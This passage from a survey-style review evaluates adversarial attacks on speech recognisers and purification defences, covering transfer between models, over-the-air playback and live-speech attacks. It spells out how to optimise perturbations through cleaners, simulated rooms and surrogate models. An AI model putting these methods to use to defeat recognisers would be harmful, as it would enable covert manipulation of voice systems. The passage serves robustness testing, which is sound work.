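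Żelasko and colleagues used a neural vocoder to turn the spectrogram back into sound. Against PGD noise of at most 0.01 per sample, this lowered DeepSpeech 2's WER from 97.5% to 38.4%, but raised the WER on clean speech from 10.9% to 14.1%. Mehlman, Sreeram and colleagues (2022), in *Mel Frequency Spectral Domain Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems*, added random noise to the mel spectrogram before the vocoder turned it back into sound. They compared 100 adversarial recordings with the originals, found that PGD had mostly changed the lower frequency bands, and put more of their noise there. This choice assumes that later attacks will concentrate on the same bands.

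Randomised smoothing instead adds noise to the waveform, transcribes several noisy copies and combines the results. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, found that 100 noisy copies of a sentence typically gave 100 different transcripts, so voting on whole transcripts would not work. They used ROVER, a program that aligns the transcripts and picks the most common word at each position. If three copies give "close the back door", "close the bag door" and "clothes the back door", the result is "close the back door". The added noise also causes recognition errors. At the higher of two noise levels, DeepSpeech 2's WER on unattacked speech was 63%, but training on noisy speech and voting over 16 copies reduced this to 12%, compared with 9.7% without any noise.

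Smoothing also comes with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose that, with random noise of standard deviation σ, the transcript stays within a chosen WER of some sentence with probability p, where p is more than one half. Then it still does so more than half the time after an attacker adds any δ for which

‖δ‖₂ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.02 and p = 0.99, the limit is 0.047. Ten seconds of speech with an RMS level of 0.1 has a norm of 40, so the guarantee covers only noise at least 59 dB below the speech. Resynthesis alone, at the −1.3 dB that El Hajal and Magimai.-Doss measured, would change this recording by about 46, a thousand times the limit. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover feature-vocoder attacks. Olivier and Raj also couldn't compute it for real recordings, because that takes tens of thousands of transcriptions per sentence.

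AudioPure, the defence that Wu and colleagues propose, uses a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into natural audio in many small steps. It first mixes noise into the recording x:

xₙ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · z

Here z is random noise, and a falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the number of steps n grows. The model then removes noise for the same number of steps. The added noise is supposed to drown the adversarial noise, and the model should restore only the speech. By default, AudioPure takes 3 of the model's 200 steps. The right number depends on the attack:

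| Limit on PGD noise, per sample | 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 94% | 89% | 84% | 67% |
| 0.016 | 0% | 53% | 69% | 63% |

The percentages are the accuracy on spoken digits. Too few steps leave strong adversarial noise in place, and too many erase the speech itself.

Kayhan and Yan (2026), in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, adjust the strength of cleaning to each recording. They clean it lightly, measure how much a deepfake detector's score changes, and clean it thoroughly only if the change is large. This spares most ordinary recordings the thorough cleaning, but it relies on the same assumption as WaveGuard, that adversarial audio is fragile.

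### From defence to attack

Researchers used vocoders to defend against adversarial audio at least five years before Liao and colleagues used one to produce it. Żelasko and colleagues describe the defence as projecting the attacked recording onto the set of clean recordings and rebuilding it from that projection.

Hussain and colleagues also identified two obstacles for an attacker. To get past the mel conversion, a perturbation would have to survive in the mel spectrogram, which they expected would make it hard to hide from listeners. To get past their linear predictive coding transformation, which models the vocal tract, the attacker would have to change the phonetic information in the speech. The feature-vocoder attack overcomes both obstacles by design, since it changes features that carry phonetic information and uses the vocoder to make the result sound natural.

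This suggests an argument for why cleaning should fail:

1. Cleaning removes whatever does not look like speech.
2. A vocoder's output looks like speech.
3. The adversarial change therefore survives.

Liao and colleagues argue similarly that defences designed for waveform noise are less suited to their samples. They tested this on English with Whisper-small. The table gives WERs in percent.

| Attack | No defence | Low-pass | WaveGuard | AudioPure | Voting |
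|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 6.5 | 6.8 | 6.2 | 4.8 |
| PGD | 61.1 | 16.3 | 15.5 | 8.4 | 45.6 |
| SlothSpeech | 39.5 | 14.9 | 15.0 | 8.7 | 28.5 |
| MI-FGSM | 77.7 | 39.2 | 32.3 | 27.3 | 76.1 |
| VMI-FGSM | 78.8 | 42.0 | 55.4 | 42.4 | 78.3 |
| Muting prefix | 99.5 | 7.5 | 7.6 | 6.8 | 79.5 |
| Feature-vocoder attack | 75.4 | 68.4 | 57.0 | 70.9 | 78.6 |

The feature-vocoder attack leads VMI-FGSM by 26 points under the low-pass filter and 28 under AudioPure, but by less than 2 under WaveGuard. Under voting, the lead is 0.3 points, and the muting prefix slightly outperforms both attacks.

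The voting defence barely works against any of the attacks, so its column gives little information about them. Liao and colleagues call it "PVP Vote" without explaining the name. Their references suggest it is a version of Olivier and Raj's method, but its WER on clean speech is almost the same as with no defence, so they may have added very little noise. They also don't give the filter's cut-off, the number of diffusion steps, or which of WaveGuard's five transformations they used.

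### Does cleaning remove what isn't speech?

For Whisper, the mel conversion can't work in quite this way. Whisper's only audio input is a log-mel spectrogram, so any change that causes a transcription error, including PGD noise, must be present in that spectrogram. If WaveGuard's mel conversion protects Whisper, most of the protection has to come from converting the spectrogram back to audio. Hussain and colleagues argue that, for recognisers that use mel features, errors in estimating the magnitudes and phases during this step distort the audio enough to change the features the recogniser computes from it. Such errors disturb the adversarial pattern whether or not it resembles speech.

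A comparison of two vocoders by Mehlman and colleagues also suggests that reducing speech to a mel spectrogram is not enough to discard the adversarial content. Both vocoders started from mel spectrograms, but under one PGD attack, MelGAN lowered DeepSpeech 2's WER only from 87.9% to 84.2%, while WaveGAN, on a smaller set of recordings, lowered it from 85.6% to 39.2%. Mehlman and colleagues think WaveGAN may benefit from also taking random noise as input.

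Added noise may also provide most of AudioPure's protection. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested AudioPure with and without its denoising stage on a system that checks speakers' identities. The error rates under attack were very close, so most of the protection in this test came from the added noise. Speech recognition may depend more on the denoising, since every word needs to be clear, but the result casts doubt on the idea that the denoising model recognises speech and removes everything else.

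The low-pass filter doesn't distinguish speech from other sound, and its result may have a simpler explanation. The feature-vocoder attack penalises energy above 6,000 hertz, so if the filter's cut-off was near that frequency, it had little of the adversarial change to remove. Repeating the test with cut-offs from 3,000 to 7,000 hertz would show whether the cut-off affects the result.

### Does speech-like audio come through unchanged?

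Listeners made few errors on Liao and colleagues' clips, which supports the claim that the audio resembles speech. Liao and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.97 between the mel spectrograms of one adversarial clip and its original. However, a recording can resemble speech as a whole while the small part that misleads the recogniser does not. A tester could measure how much a cleaner changes the spectrograms of the original recording, the resynthesis control and the adversarial clip. If the cleaner changes the adversarial clip no more than it changes the control, it is treating the perturbation as part of the speech.

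The low-pass filter, WaveGuard and AudioPure each added between 1.4 and 2.0 points to the WER on clean recordings, so they alter even real speech. An adversarial change could look exactly like speech and still not survive alterations of that size. The feature-vocoder attack lost 18 points under WaveGuard.

Of the four results, only the one for AudioPure clearly fits the argument. Transferability between recognisers would explain more of the table. A cleaner followed by Whisper is in effect a different recogniser, so audio that transfers well should also survive cleaning. VMI-FGSM was designed to transfer, and it survives better than PGD under every cleaner. The feature-vocoder attack also transfers well, and this explanation does not require the perturbation to look like speech.

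These results also don't test WaveGuard as a detector, and a short calculation suggests it might have done better as one. The number of word edits between two transcripts is at least the difference between their error counts and at most the sum. If the reported WERs pool the same recordings, the two transcripts of attacked speech differ by at least 75.4 − 57.0 = 18.4 edits per hundred spoken words. The two transcripts of clean speech differ by at most 4.8 + 6.8 = 11.6, so the transcripts of attacked speech must differ more on average. It is unknown whether a threshold could separate individual recordings without too many false alarms, but anyone with the transcripts could find out in minutes.

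### Two oddities in the Mandarin results

Liao and colleagues repeated the tests on Mandarin, with a fine-tuned Whisper-small as the surrogate. These figures are CERs in percent.

| Attack | No defence | Low-pass | WaveGuard | AudioPure | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.29 | 10.03 | 7.74 | 27.67 | 5.75 |
| PGD | 69.01 | 26.30 | 12.67 | 26.71 | 64.27 |
| MI-FGSM | 79.87 | 51.71 | 59.45 | 33.49 | 74.18 |
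| VMI-FGSM | 80.36 | 43.38 | 57.13 | 43.73 | 79.82 |
| Muting prefix | 94.47 | 6.74 | 6.89 | 5.96 | 75.24 |
| Feature-vocoder attack | 72.25 | 72.10 | 70.34 | 69.92 | 75.31 |

With AudioPure in place, the CER is 27.67% on clean speech but only 5.96% on the same speech with a muting prefix. Because the speech is the same, AudioPure should degrade both sets to a similar degree.

Until someone reruns the test, the 27.67% error rate on clean speech is not a usable estimate of how much AudioPure harms recognition. AudioPure's model was trained on English digits and might well damage Mandarin sentences. Kayhan and Yan also point out that it handles single-word commands, and that a later method, WavePurifier, extended diffusion cleaning to longer utterances. These limits could explain a high error rate on clean speech, but not why the muted recordings were recognised so well, or why AudioPure added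 only 1.4 points to the error rate on English sentences. Recordings with the muting prefix also have lower error rates than clean speech under the low-pass filter and WaveGuard, so a single misprint is unlikely. Perhaps the clean recordings were processed with different settings or came from a different subset.

The VMI-FGSM results are also odd. Under the low-pass filter, WaveGuard, AudioPure and all four kinds of adversarial training, the Mandarin figure equals the English one multiplied by 1.0319, to two decimal places. For AudioPure, 42.38 × 1.0319 = 43.73. The two sets of figures come from different recordings and surrogates, and the English figures count words while the Mandarin ones count characters, so separate measurements would be very unlikely to produce the same ratio seven times. We can't tell from the table how the pattern arose or which language's figures are affected.

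This matters because VMI-FGSM is the strongest noise attack in most of the English comparisons, including the 36-point gap for adversarially trained recognisers. The MI-FGSM figures don't show this pattern. In English, the feature-vocoder attack beats MI-FGSM by 29 points under the low-pass filter, 25 under WaveGuard and 44 under AudioPure. So its advantage over noise computed without regard to the cleaner doesn't depend on the VMI-FGSM figures, though the size of the advantage may.

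### How a cleaner can hide adversarial examples from an attack

None of Liao and colleagues' attacks took the cleaners into account. An adaptive attack would include the cleaner in its search, and adaptive attacks have overturned results in speech recognition before. Hussain and colleagues describe a detector that transcribed the first part of a recording separately and compared the result with the start of the full transcript. Its designers had tested it against attackers who knew the method, but Tramèr and colleagues (2020) later fooled it every time by including several possible cutting points in the attack's loss.

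Gradient masking can make such an attack fail even when the defence is not robust. Adversarial examples still exist, but the gradient does not lead to them. Suppose a cleaner rounds every sample to the nearest tenth. A sample of 0.23 becomes 0.2, and a tiny change to the sample does not alter that output, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Yet raising the sample to 0.26 would change the output to 0.3.

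The usual remedy for rounding is the straight-through estimator. The attack runs the real cleaner C on the way forward, but on the way back it pretends that the cleaner did nothing:

∇ₓ L(f(C(x)), y) ≈ ∇_u L(f(u), y), evaluated at u = C(x)

The straight-through estimator belongs to a wider method that Hussain and colleagues credit to Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in which any differentiable approximation of the cleaner can supply the gradient, provided it is good enough. In Hussain and colleagues' tests, attacks with the straight-through estimator used quiet noise to defeat rounding and a filter, but failed against the mel conversion. If they had stopped there, the mel conversion would have looked stronger than it was. They wrote a differentiable version of it and tried again, looking for noise that produced the attacker's phrase both with and without the transformation.

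| Transformation | Average largest change to a sample | Noise relative to speech | Recordings classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.003 | −44 dB | 50% |
| Rounding | 0.007 | −37 dB | 50% |
| Downsampling | 0.010 | −33 dB | 50% |
| Mel conversion | 0.015 | −29 dB | 95.5% |
| Mel conversion, louder noise allowed | 0.075 | −15 dB | 50% |

Half the recordings were adversarial, so 50% is no better than chance. The mel conversion held out much longer than the others, but only against attacks that added noise to produce a particular phrase.

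Random cleaners mask gradients differently, because the direction that helps on one draw of the noise may not help on the next. Suppose the true gradient for one sample is 1, and each draw adds an error with a standard deviation of 5. A single draw then has the right sign 58% of the time. Averaging 16 draws raises this to 79%, so the attack makes steadier progress. Researchers call this "expectation over transformation". With 16 draws, PGD noise at 35 dB raised the WER of Olivier and Raj's smoothed recogniser from 29% to 34%. Mehlman and colleagues averaged only five draws and saw a larger effect on MelGAN with added mel noise, from 52.4% to 63.3%.

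Żelasko and colleagues found that the vocoder lost most of its protective effect when the attacker computed gradients through both it and the recogniser. With a recogniser trained on noisy speech, this raised the WER under a targeted attack from 37.2% to 97.6%. The attacker's phrase still didn't appear, which is why the paper's abstract describes the vocoder as a useful countermeasure, but the defence failed for anyone who needs an accurate transcript.

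The evidence for AudioPure is better. When Wu and colleagues computed gradients through the whole diffusion process, 100 steps of PGD left accuracy on spoken digits at 84%, compared with 71% for adversarial training. But the noise was quiet, at most 0.002 per sample, and the classifier only had to tell ten digits apart. Liao and colleagues allowed PGD ten times as much noise. Their 8.4% for PGD under AudioPure probably has more to do with the attack ignoring the cleaner than with AudioPure.

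In *De-AntiFake*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025) study a setting with the roles reversed, where speakers add noise to their recordings to prevent voice cloning and cloners clean it off. They found it difficult to make protective noise that survived their cleaner, even with its full gradients. This could be because the cleaner is robust or because the gradients were poor. Their method would also be hard to use in front of a recogniser, because it guides the cleaning with the text of the recording, which a recogniser does not have until it has finished. Using the text this way also assumes that the noise barely affects the phonemes, which may not be true of the feature-vocoder attack.

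### Putting the cleaner inside the feature-vocoder attack

A full test would add the cleaner to the objective of the feature-vocoder attack:

maximise over δ: (1/K) · Σₖ L(f(C(V(q + δ), rₖ)), y) − λ · P, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ‖q‖

Each rₖ is a fresh draw of the cleaner's random noise, and K is the number of draws. The search doesn't need a gradient through ROVER's vote, because the correct word can't easily win when most noisy copies get it wrong. With 16 draws, the search would take at most 16 times the original 10 seconds per recording, plus the cleaner's computing time. For 999 recordings, that is at most about 44 hours on one graphics processor, excluding the cleaner's time.

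The tester should also compute the noise attacks through each cleaner, with the same minimum audio quality. VMI-FGSM computed through AudioPure might close much of the 28-point gap, or the feature-vocoder attack might gain just as much. The resynthesis control should go through each cleaner too, since a vocoder and a cleaner together may distort speech more than either does alone.

Several signs suggest that a cleaner's good results come from a weak attack:

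- More steps or more random draws keep raising the error rate. With AudioPure, Wu and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off after about 70 steps and that extra draws barely mattered, which is reassuring.
- The error rate stays low even when the attacker may change the audio almost without limit. A working attack should then succeed every time.
- Noise computed without the cleaner does more damage than noise computed through it.
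- Attacked speech scores better than clean speech.
- The only attack that takes the cleaner into account is a targeted one, and the report gives its success at producing the phrase but not the WER against the spoken words.

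## Testing unknown recognisers, and audio played aloud

An attacker may have no copy of the recogniser, and the audio may have to cross a room before a microphone picks it up. Either obstacle can make an attack fail, and testers can easily mistake that failure for robustness.

### Why an example made on one model can fool another

An attacker who has only a surrogate model points the noise along the surrogate's gradient instead of the target's. With noise of length ε, the target's loss then rises by about

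ε · ‖g_t‖ · cos θ

Here g_t is the gradient of the target's loss, and θ is the angle between the two gradients. Noise computed on the target has a cosine of 1. Ten seconds of speech contain 160,000 samples, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of about 1/400. If the cosine between surrogate and target is 1/20, the transferred noise is 20 times as effective as typical random noise of the same energy, but only a twentieth as effective as noise computed on the target. An attack can therefore transfer even when the two models have only a little in common. Louder noise can make up for a poor match, but at a cosine of 1/20 it would have to be 26 dB louder.

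The formula also shows why an attack's failure to transfer is weak evidence of robustness. A low error rate can come from a small ‖g_t‖, which means the target is less sensitive to its worst noise, or from a small cos θ, which depends on the tester's choice of surrogate.

Xie and colleagues trained a noise generator on HuBERT and tested it on wav2vec 2.0, where it raised the WER only from 2.0% to 3.9%. A tester whose only surrogate was HuBERT might have concluded that wav2vec 2.0 was nearly immune, but a generator trained on wav2vec 2.0 itself, with the same timing and the same 20 dB limit, raised the WER to 32.7%.

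Targeted attacks transfer less easily than untargeted ones, because the recogniser under attack has to produce one particular wrong transcript. Abdullah and colleagues concluded in 2022 that optimised targeted attacks were unlikely to transfer between real-world recognisers. The results below count any wrong transcript as a success.

### Results that seem to conflict

Liao and colleagues computed feature-vocoder examples on Whisper-small and gave the same audio to other recognisers. On average, the WER was 26.6 points higher than under the strongest older attack. On HuBERT, the WER stayed above 30% with every defence they tried. On wav2vec 2.0, a low-pass filter raised the WER from 42% to 48%.

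Xie and colleagues tested transfer in the opposite direction, from CTC models to Whisper-small, and found almost none. Their four attacks were the generator trained on wav2vec 2.0, the same design trained on HuBERT, a version that knew the upcoming words, and a universal noise. However, other researchers have misled a larger Whisper model with audio computed on DeepSpeech 2, also a CTC model.

| Attack | Computed on | Tested on | SNR | WER |
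|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, four attacks | wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT | Whisper-small | 20 dB, for three seconds | 4.1–5.3% (clean: about 4%) |
| Jin, Su and colleagues, FAAG | DeepSpeech 2 | Whisper-large-v3 | 15.0 dB | 31.4% |
| The same with a WavLM term | DeepSpeech 2 | Whisper-large-v3 | 13.1 dB | 63.6% |
| Jin, Su and colleagues, Carlini and Wagner's attack | DeepSpeech 2 | Whisper-large-v3 | 8.8 dB | 51.4% |
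| The same with a WavLM term | DeepSpeech 2 | Whisper-large-v3 | 8.8 dB | 77.1% |
| Jin and colleagues, universal noise by Zong and colleagues | DeepSpeech 2 | Whisper-large-v3 | Not given | 75.7% |
| Jin and colleagues, AudioShield | DeepSpeech 2 | Whisper-large-v3 | Not applicable | 96.8% |
| Liao and colleagues, feature-vocoder attack | Whisper-small | Whisper-large | Not applicable | 53.0% |
| The same audio | Whisper-small | HuBERT | Not applicable | 39.8% |
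| The same audio | Whisper-small | wav2vec 2.0 | Not applicable | 42.1% |

The studies used different recordings, so small differences between rows are not meaningful. The gap between 5% and 97% does need explaining, and may come from the direction of transfer, loudness or the search space.

Xie and colleagues attribute their result to the difference between CTC models and encoder–decoder models such as Whisper. But DeepSpeech 2 is also a CTC model, and attacks computed on it still transferred to Whisper. DeepSpeech 2 works from a spectrogram, as Whisper does, whereas wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT take the raw waveform, so the obstacle may be the input stage rather than CTC. Xie and colleagues list Whisper's input stage as a possible cause, along with language modelling by its decoder and the clean speech on both sides of the three-second noise.

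Even within those three seconds, the median recording had no errors, so the attacks' weak effect was not just a result of averaging over the whole recording. But three of the four attacks share one generator design, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The results support only the conclusion that quiet, brief noise computed on two waveform-input models does not transfer to Whisper-small. They don't show that Whisper-small is robust. Liao and colleagues reached a WER of 61% with PGD computed on Whisper-small itself, though they used louder noise throughout the recording.

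The successful noise attacks on Whisper all had a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) below 20 dB, some of them far below. The universal noise by Zong and colleagues scored near the bottom of the scale with both listeners and quality predictors. Loudness alone is still a poor explanation, because the pattern of the noise also matters a great deal. Noise at 8.8 dB has about an eighth of the speech's energy, whereas Olivier and Raj needed white noise with as much energy as the speech to bring the largest Whisper model to a WER of 33%. Adding the WavLM term to Carlini and Wagner's attack raised the WER by another 26 points with the SNR practically unchanged.

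In *SOUNDBREAK*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) argue the opposite. They computed shared noises on a model that answers questions about video with sound, then played them to Whisper digitally. The noises that distorted the sound most succeeded more than 97% of the time, while the others had little effect. The researchers concluded that speech recognisers respond mainly to the size of the distortion. Their strongest noise had about 14 times the energy of the original sound, which any recogniser would struggle with. But another noise that succeeded 97% of the time was less than 1 dB louder than one that rarely succeeded. If the levels were similar on the speech recordings, size alone can't explain that difference in success either.

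**Search space.** Liao and colleagues' comparison is the most useful here because all the attacks used the same surrogate, recordings and minimum quality scores. The feature-vocoder attack transferred much better than the noise attacks. Part of its advantage on HuBERT may arise because WavLM belongs to the same family of networks, so a change in WavLM's features may also be a large change in HuBERT's. Recognisers may also differ in how well they handle vocoded speech, which only a resynthesis control on each target would show.

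AudioShield's result depends on its latent limit as well as its search space. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the limit from 0.5 to 0.1, the WER on Whisper was only 10% for a single speaker and 43% for a collection of many speakers. The 96.8% figure also excludes transcripts that repeated one short string many times.

None of these studies varied one factor at a time. A tester could do this with three surrogates: Whisper-small, a CTC model that takes spectrograms and a CTC model that takes waveforms. Computing noise on each at 10 and 20 dB, for whole recordings and for three-second stretches, would separate the effect of direction from those of loudness and duration. Running the feature-vocoder attack and its resynthesis control on the same recordings would show the effect of the search space.

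### Shared gradient directions

Zhang and colleagues tested whether T-SemAttack transfers because its surrogate encoders are sensitive to the same directions. They scaled gradients to equal length and used singular value decomposition to find the single direction that best fits them. They then attacked 30 recordings in three ways, each with the same noise budget. HuBERT's WER was 192% under the full attack, 155% with only the shared direction, and 26% with that direction removed.

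These figures fit the idea of a common weakness, but HuBERT was one of the surrogates. Suppose that each of four surrogates contributes one gradient uᵢ of length 1. The decomposition chooses the direction v that maximises

(u₁ · v)² + (u₂ · v)² + (u₃ · v)² + (u₄ · v)²

This sum is at least 1 even if the four gradients are all perpendicular, in which case the models have no direction in common. The root-mean-square cosine between v and the four gradients is therefore at least 0.5, compared with about 1/400 for a random direction in ten seconds of audio. The "shared" direction could do heavy damage to HuBERT just because HuBERT helped to define it. A better test would calculate the direction without HuBERT and then use it to attack HuBERT.

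### Results on current recognisers

The tests on recognisers outside the surrogate set are stronger evidence. Zhang and colleagues tested four recent open models and three commercial services. The random noise in this table is slightly louder than the computed noise.

| Recogniser | One speaker: random noise | One speaker: T-SemAttack | Many speakers: random noise | Many speakers: T-SemAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
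| Qwen3-ASR | 2.6% | 27.4% | 1.7% | 37.4% |
| VibeVoice-ASR | 2.7% | 63.6% | 3.9% | 103.9% |
| FireRedASR | 2.9% | 33.5% | 11.0% | 65.4% |
| Fun-ASR | 2.5% | 43.7% | 2.1% | 63.8% |
| Commercial services, average | 4.7% | 38.6% | 5.3% | 50.4% |

Waveform noise can transfer widely at an average SNR of 16 to 18 dB, so an attacker doesn't need a vocoder to attack an unknown recogniser. VibeVoice-ASR made more than twice as many errors as Qwen3-ASR, but this doesn't establish that Qwen3-ASR is more robust, because its gradients may match the surrogates' less closely.

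Zhang and colleagues suggest that the attack transfers because many encoders start from mel features and learn similar representations of speech. Some recognisers also derive from the same model, such as Whisper's encoder, and noise transfers well from a public model to versions fine-tuned from it. A product's name may not reveal this, so a tester should include surrogates from several model families.

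With several surrogates, the tester can keep the most damaging version of each recording. This selection raises the error rate even for harmless changes, because it also picks out the worst ordinary mistakes. A fair control takes the worst result for each recording from the same number of random noises. Before drawing conclusions from a failed attack, the tester should also confirm that the attack works on the surrogate used to compute it and transfers to at least one other model. The language-model noise in *SOUNDBREAK* changed only 10% of correct answers on the model used to compute it, so the 4% to 5% it changed on two other models is weak evidence of their robustness.

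### Played through a loudspeaker

A loudspeaker strengthens some frequencies and weakens others, the room adds echoes, and the microphone changes the frequency balance again. Liao and colleagues tested whether the feature-vocoder attack still works after these changes. They took 100 English utterances spoken by three people, played the audio through a loudspeaker indoors at a fixed volume, and recorded it with smartphones whose microphones faced the loudspeaker. The WER was 7.45% for the original speech and 78.23% for the adversarial audio.

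The clean playback shows that the room and devices did not cause most of the errors. The vocoder's share is less certain, because nobody played resynthesised speech without an attack. Resynthesis usually adds a point or two to the error rate on digital files, and it would have to add far more after playback to explain a rise of 71 points. But a vocoder's small artefacts and a room's echoes might do more damage together than separately, so a precise estimate would need that control.

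The 78% is slightly higher than the 75% for digital files, but those files were different recordings, so the comparison doesn't show that playback strengthens the attack. The test included no noise attack, so it also doesn't show that feature changes survive playback better than added noise. The 100 utterances came from only three speakers, so they provide less information than 100 unrelated recordings would.

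Jin and colleagues played AudioShield clips from a laptop to three voice assistants at 10, 20 and 50 centimetres. Each assistant heard ten clips at each distance, and 62 of the 90 combinations counted as successes, or 69%. They played every clip three times and kept the best result. If each playing succeeded independently with probability q, the best of three would succeed with probability

1 − (1 − q)³

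If repeated playings of one clip were independent, a value of 69% would correspond to a single-playing rate, q, of about 32%. They are unlikely to be independent, so the actual rate for a single playing is probably between 32% and 69%.

The same test shows why clean playback is an essential control. Some of the older noise attacks succeeded more often at 20 centimetres than at 10. Jin and colleagues found that the assistants transcribed most words correctly at the shorter distance, and attributed the extra errors at 20 centimetres to background noise. Those errors counted as successes for the attack, although the distance, rather than the attack, may have caused them.

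A fuller test would play the original speech, the resynthesis control, the adversarial audio and a noise attack in random order at each position. Repeating the test in ten rooms would give more information about robustness than playing the audio ten more times in one room.

### Simulating rooms during the search

Attackers can prepare for playback by including many rooms in the search. A room impulse response h describes what a microphone would record if the loudspeaker produced a single click: first the direct sound, then its echoes. The room's effect on any other audio x′ is a convolution, which adds up delayed and weakened copies:

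(h ∗ x′)[n] = Σₖ h[k] · x′[n − k]

Suppose h = (1, 0, 0.5), so an echo at half strength arrives two samples after the direct sound. The samples (0.2, −0.1, 0.4) then become (0.2, −0.1, 0.5, −0.05, 0.2). The third value is 0.4 plus half of the 0.2 that came two samples earlier. In a real room, an echo that travels 3.4 metres farther than the direct sound arrives about 10 milliseconds, or 160 samples, later.

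Convolution is differentiable, so the attack can compute gradients through it. An untargeted attack would

maximise over δ the average, over impulse responses h, of L(f(h ∗ x′), y)

This is the same averaging that attackers use against random cleaners. Jin and colleagues used 615 impulse responses recorded in real places. Liao and colleagues report no such step, which makes their playback result more striking. However, they tested only one setting.

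Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, measured what each kind of simulation contributes to a targeted waveform attack with full access to wav2vec 2.0. The search used more than 700 simulated rooms at every step, varying the positions of the walls, loudspeaker and microphone. It also filtered the audio to imitate the devices, shifted it randomly in time and penalised noise above the masking threshold. A portable loudspeaker then played each finished clip ten times to a laptop.

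| Simulation during the search | Exact phrase, out of ten playings | WER against the attacker's phrase | Time to generate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steps | 4 | 9% | 11.5 hours |
| No device filter | 2 | 20% | 8.2 hours |
| No time shifts | 1 | 24% | 5.0 hours |
| No room simulation | 0 | 87% | 1.1 hours |

WER here measures the distance from the attacker's phrase, so a low WER is good for the attacker. Room simulation clearly made the largest difference. The success rates are much less certain, since each row describes ten playings of one clip. Four successes out of ten have a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 69%, which doesn't cover variation between clips. The results also don't show how many of the original words were still transcribed correctly, so an untargeted attack might have succeeded without room simulation.

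Protopopov was surprised that the masking penalty, meant to make the noise less audible, also made the attack more reliable. With every simulation step but no penalty, the exact phrase never appeared and the WER was 44%. But the search raised the penalty only after the attack had worked in every simulated room, so the penalised version ran for 11.5 hours and the unpenalised version for one hour. The longer search may account for the improvement, and running the unpenalised attack for 11.5 hours would show whether it does. Listeners could still hear the noise in the penalised version.

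### Live speech

When someone is speaking live, the attacker doesn't know the next words. The attacker also can't keep listening to adjust the noise, because once the noise starts, the microphone picks up both it and the speaker.

AudioShield's universal perturbation avoids the problem. In a live test by Jin and colleagues, a Bluetooth speaker played ten clips to a laptop, which altered the speech and passed it to four commercial recognisers. The attack succeeded in 35 of the 40 cases, with a delay of 409 milliseconds. However, the laptop altered the speech after picking it up, so the adversarial audio was never played aloud. The method also needs control of the microphone signal of the person talking, which someone trying to disrupt another person's recogniser would not have.

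Xie and colleagues instead predict what the speaker will say next. Their attack listens for one to four seconds and transcribes the speech. Llama 3 8B, a language model, then continues the transcript by up to 15 tokens. If the speaker has said "please close the back", the model might add "door". A small network takes the audio so far, the transcript and the predicted text, and produces three seconds of noise. They trained this network to maximise the CTC loss of wav2vec 2.0 on the correct transcript.

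The best published result, a WER of 36%, assumes that the noise starts the moment listening stops. Generating the noise took 0.6 seconds on average, so the tests with a one-second delay are more realistic. The table shows the WER averaged over the four listening times.

| What the attacker uses | No delay | One-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| Sound so far, its transcript and guessed words | 27.9% | 17.0% |
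| Sound so far, its transcript and the recogniser's transcript of the upcoming words | 17.9% | 18.1% |
| Sound so far | 15.6% | 14.2% |
| Nothing (universal noise) | 13.8% | 12.2% |
| The whole recording (PGD) | 14.2% | 12.8% |

Adding text improves the sound-only attack by 12 points with no delay, but by less than 3 with a one-second delay. Results also vary irregularly between settings. With one second of listening, for example, the sound-only attack did better with a half-second delay than with none, so a difference of 3 points may not be reliable.

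In the second row, with no delay, guessed words helped the attack far more than an actual transcript of the upcoming speech. This doesn't fit easily with the idea that prediction makes the attack work. Xie and colleagues conclude that having text as an input matters, but that the forecast need not match what the speaker says. It is unclear why guessed words would help more than the correct ones. Training both versions several times would show whether the difference is stable.

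PGD had the whole recording, the correct transcript and the same noise limit, so its low score is probably due to a poor search. The comparison therefore doesn't show that prediction can replace access to the recorded speech.

All of these tests added the noise digitally. In a room, the noise would come from a separate loudspeaker, so its echoes and delay would differ from those of the person's voice. The tests also set the noise 20 dB below the speech in the stretch under attack, but a live attacker doesn't know how loudly the person will speak next. If the person pauses, the noise will be plainly audible, and if they speak louder, it may be too quiet to work.

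## Assessing robustness across languages

Whisper transcribes 99 languages with a single set of weights, but most researchers test their attacks on English. A good result in English is weak evidence about the other 98, most of which had far less training data. An attacker can also interfere with the model's language detection. Comparing results between languages is difficult too, because a WER of 50% in Finnish isn't equivalent to 50% in English.

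### How one model serves many languages

Whisper uses the same encoder, decoder and list of 51,865 tokens for every language. A language token at the start of the output determines which language the decoder writes. The operator can set this token or have Whisper predict it from the audio. MMS, a family of recognisers for more than 1,000 languages, instead adds a small set of weights for each language to a shared encoder.

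Liang, Ballier and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond WER* that Whisper was trained on over 430,000 hours of English, but only 13,344 of German, 1,066 of Finnish, 41 of Estonian and 21 of Basque. They recorded the probabilities the decoder gave to possible next tokens on about 10 minutes of speech in each of 20 languages other than English. In languages with more training hours, the correct token tended to rank higher and the decoder was more confident in its choices.

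Low confidence may make a language easier to attack. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.90 and the runner-up 0.05. To make the runner-up win, the attacker must raise its score relative to the correct token's by about 2.9, which is ln(0.90/0.05). If the probabilities are 0.45 and 0.30, a rise of about 0.4 is enough. The noise needed also depends on how strongly the scores respond to changes in the audio, which Liang and colleagues did not measure.

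Sharing one model also gives anyone who downloads it a surrogate for every language it covers, and lets the decoder slip into the wrong language or script even without an attack. In Liang and colleagues' pilot tests, Whisper sometimes transcribed Chinese, Japanese and Amharic speech in Latin letters, and it often misidentified Danish, Swahili and Uzbek.

### Attacks on the choice of language

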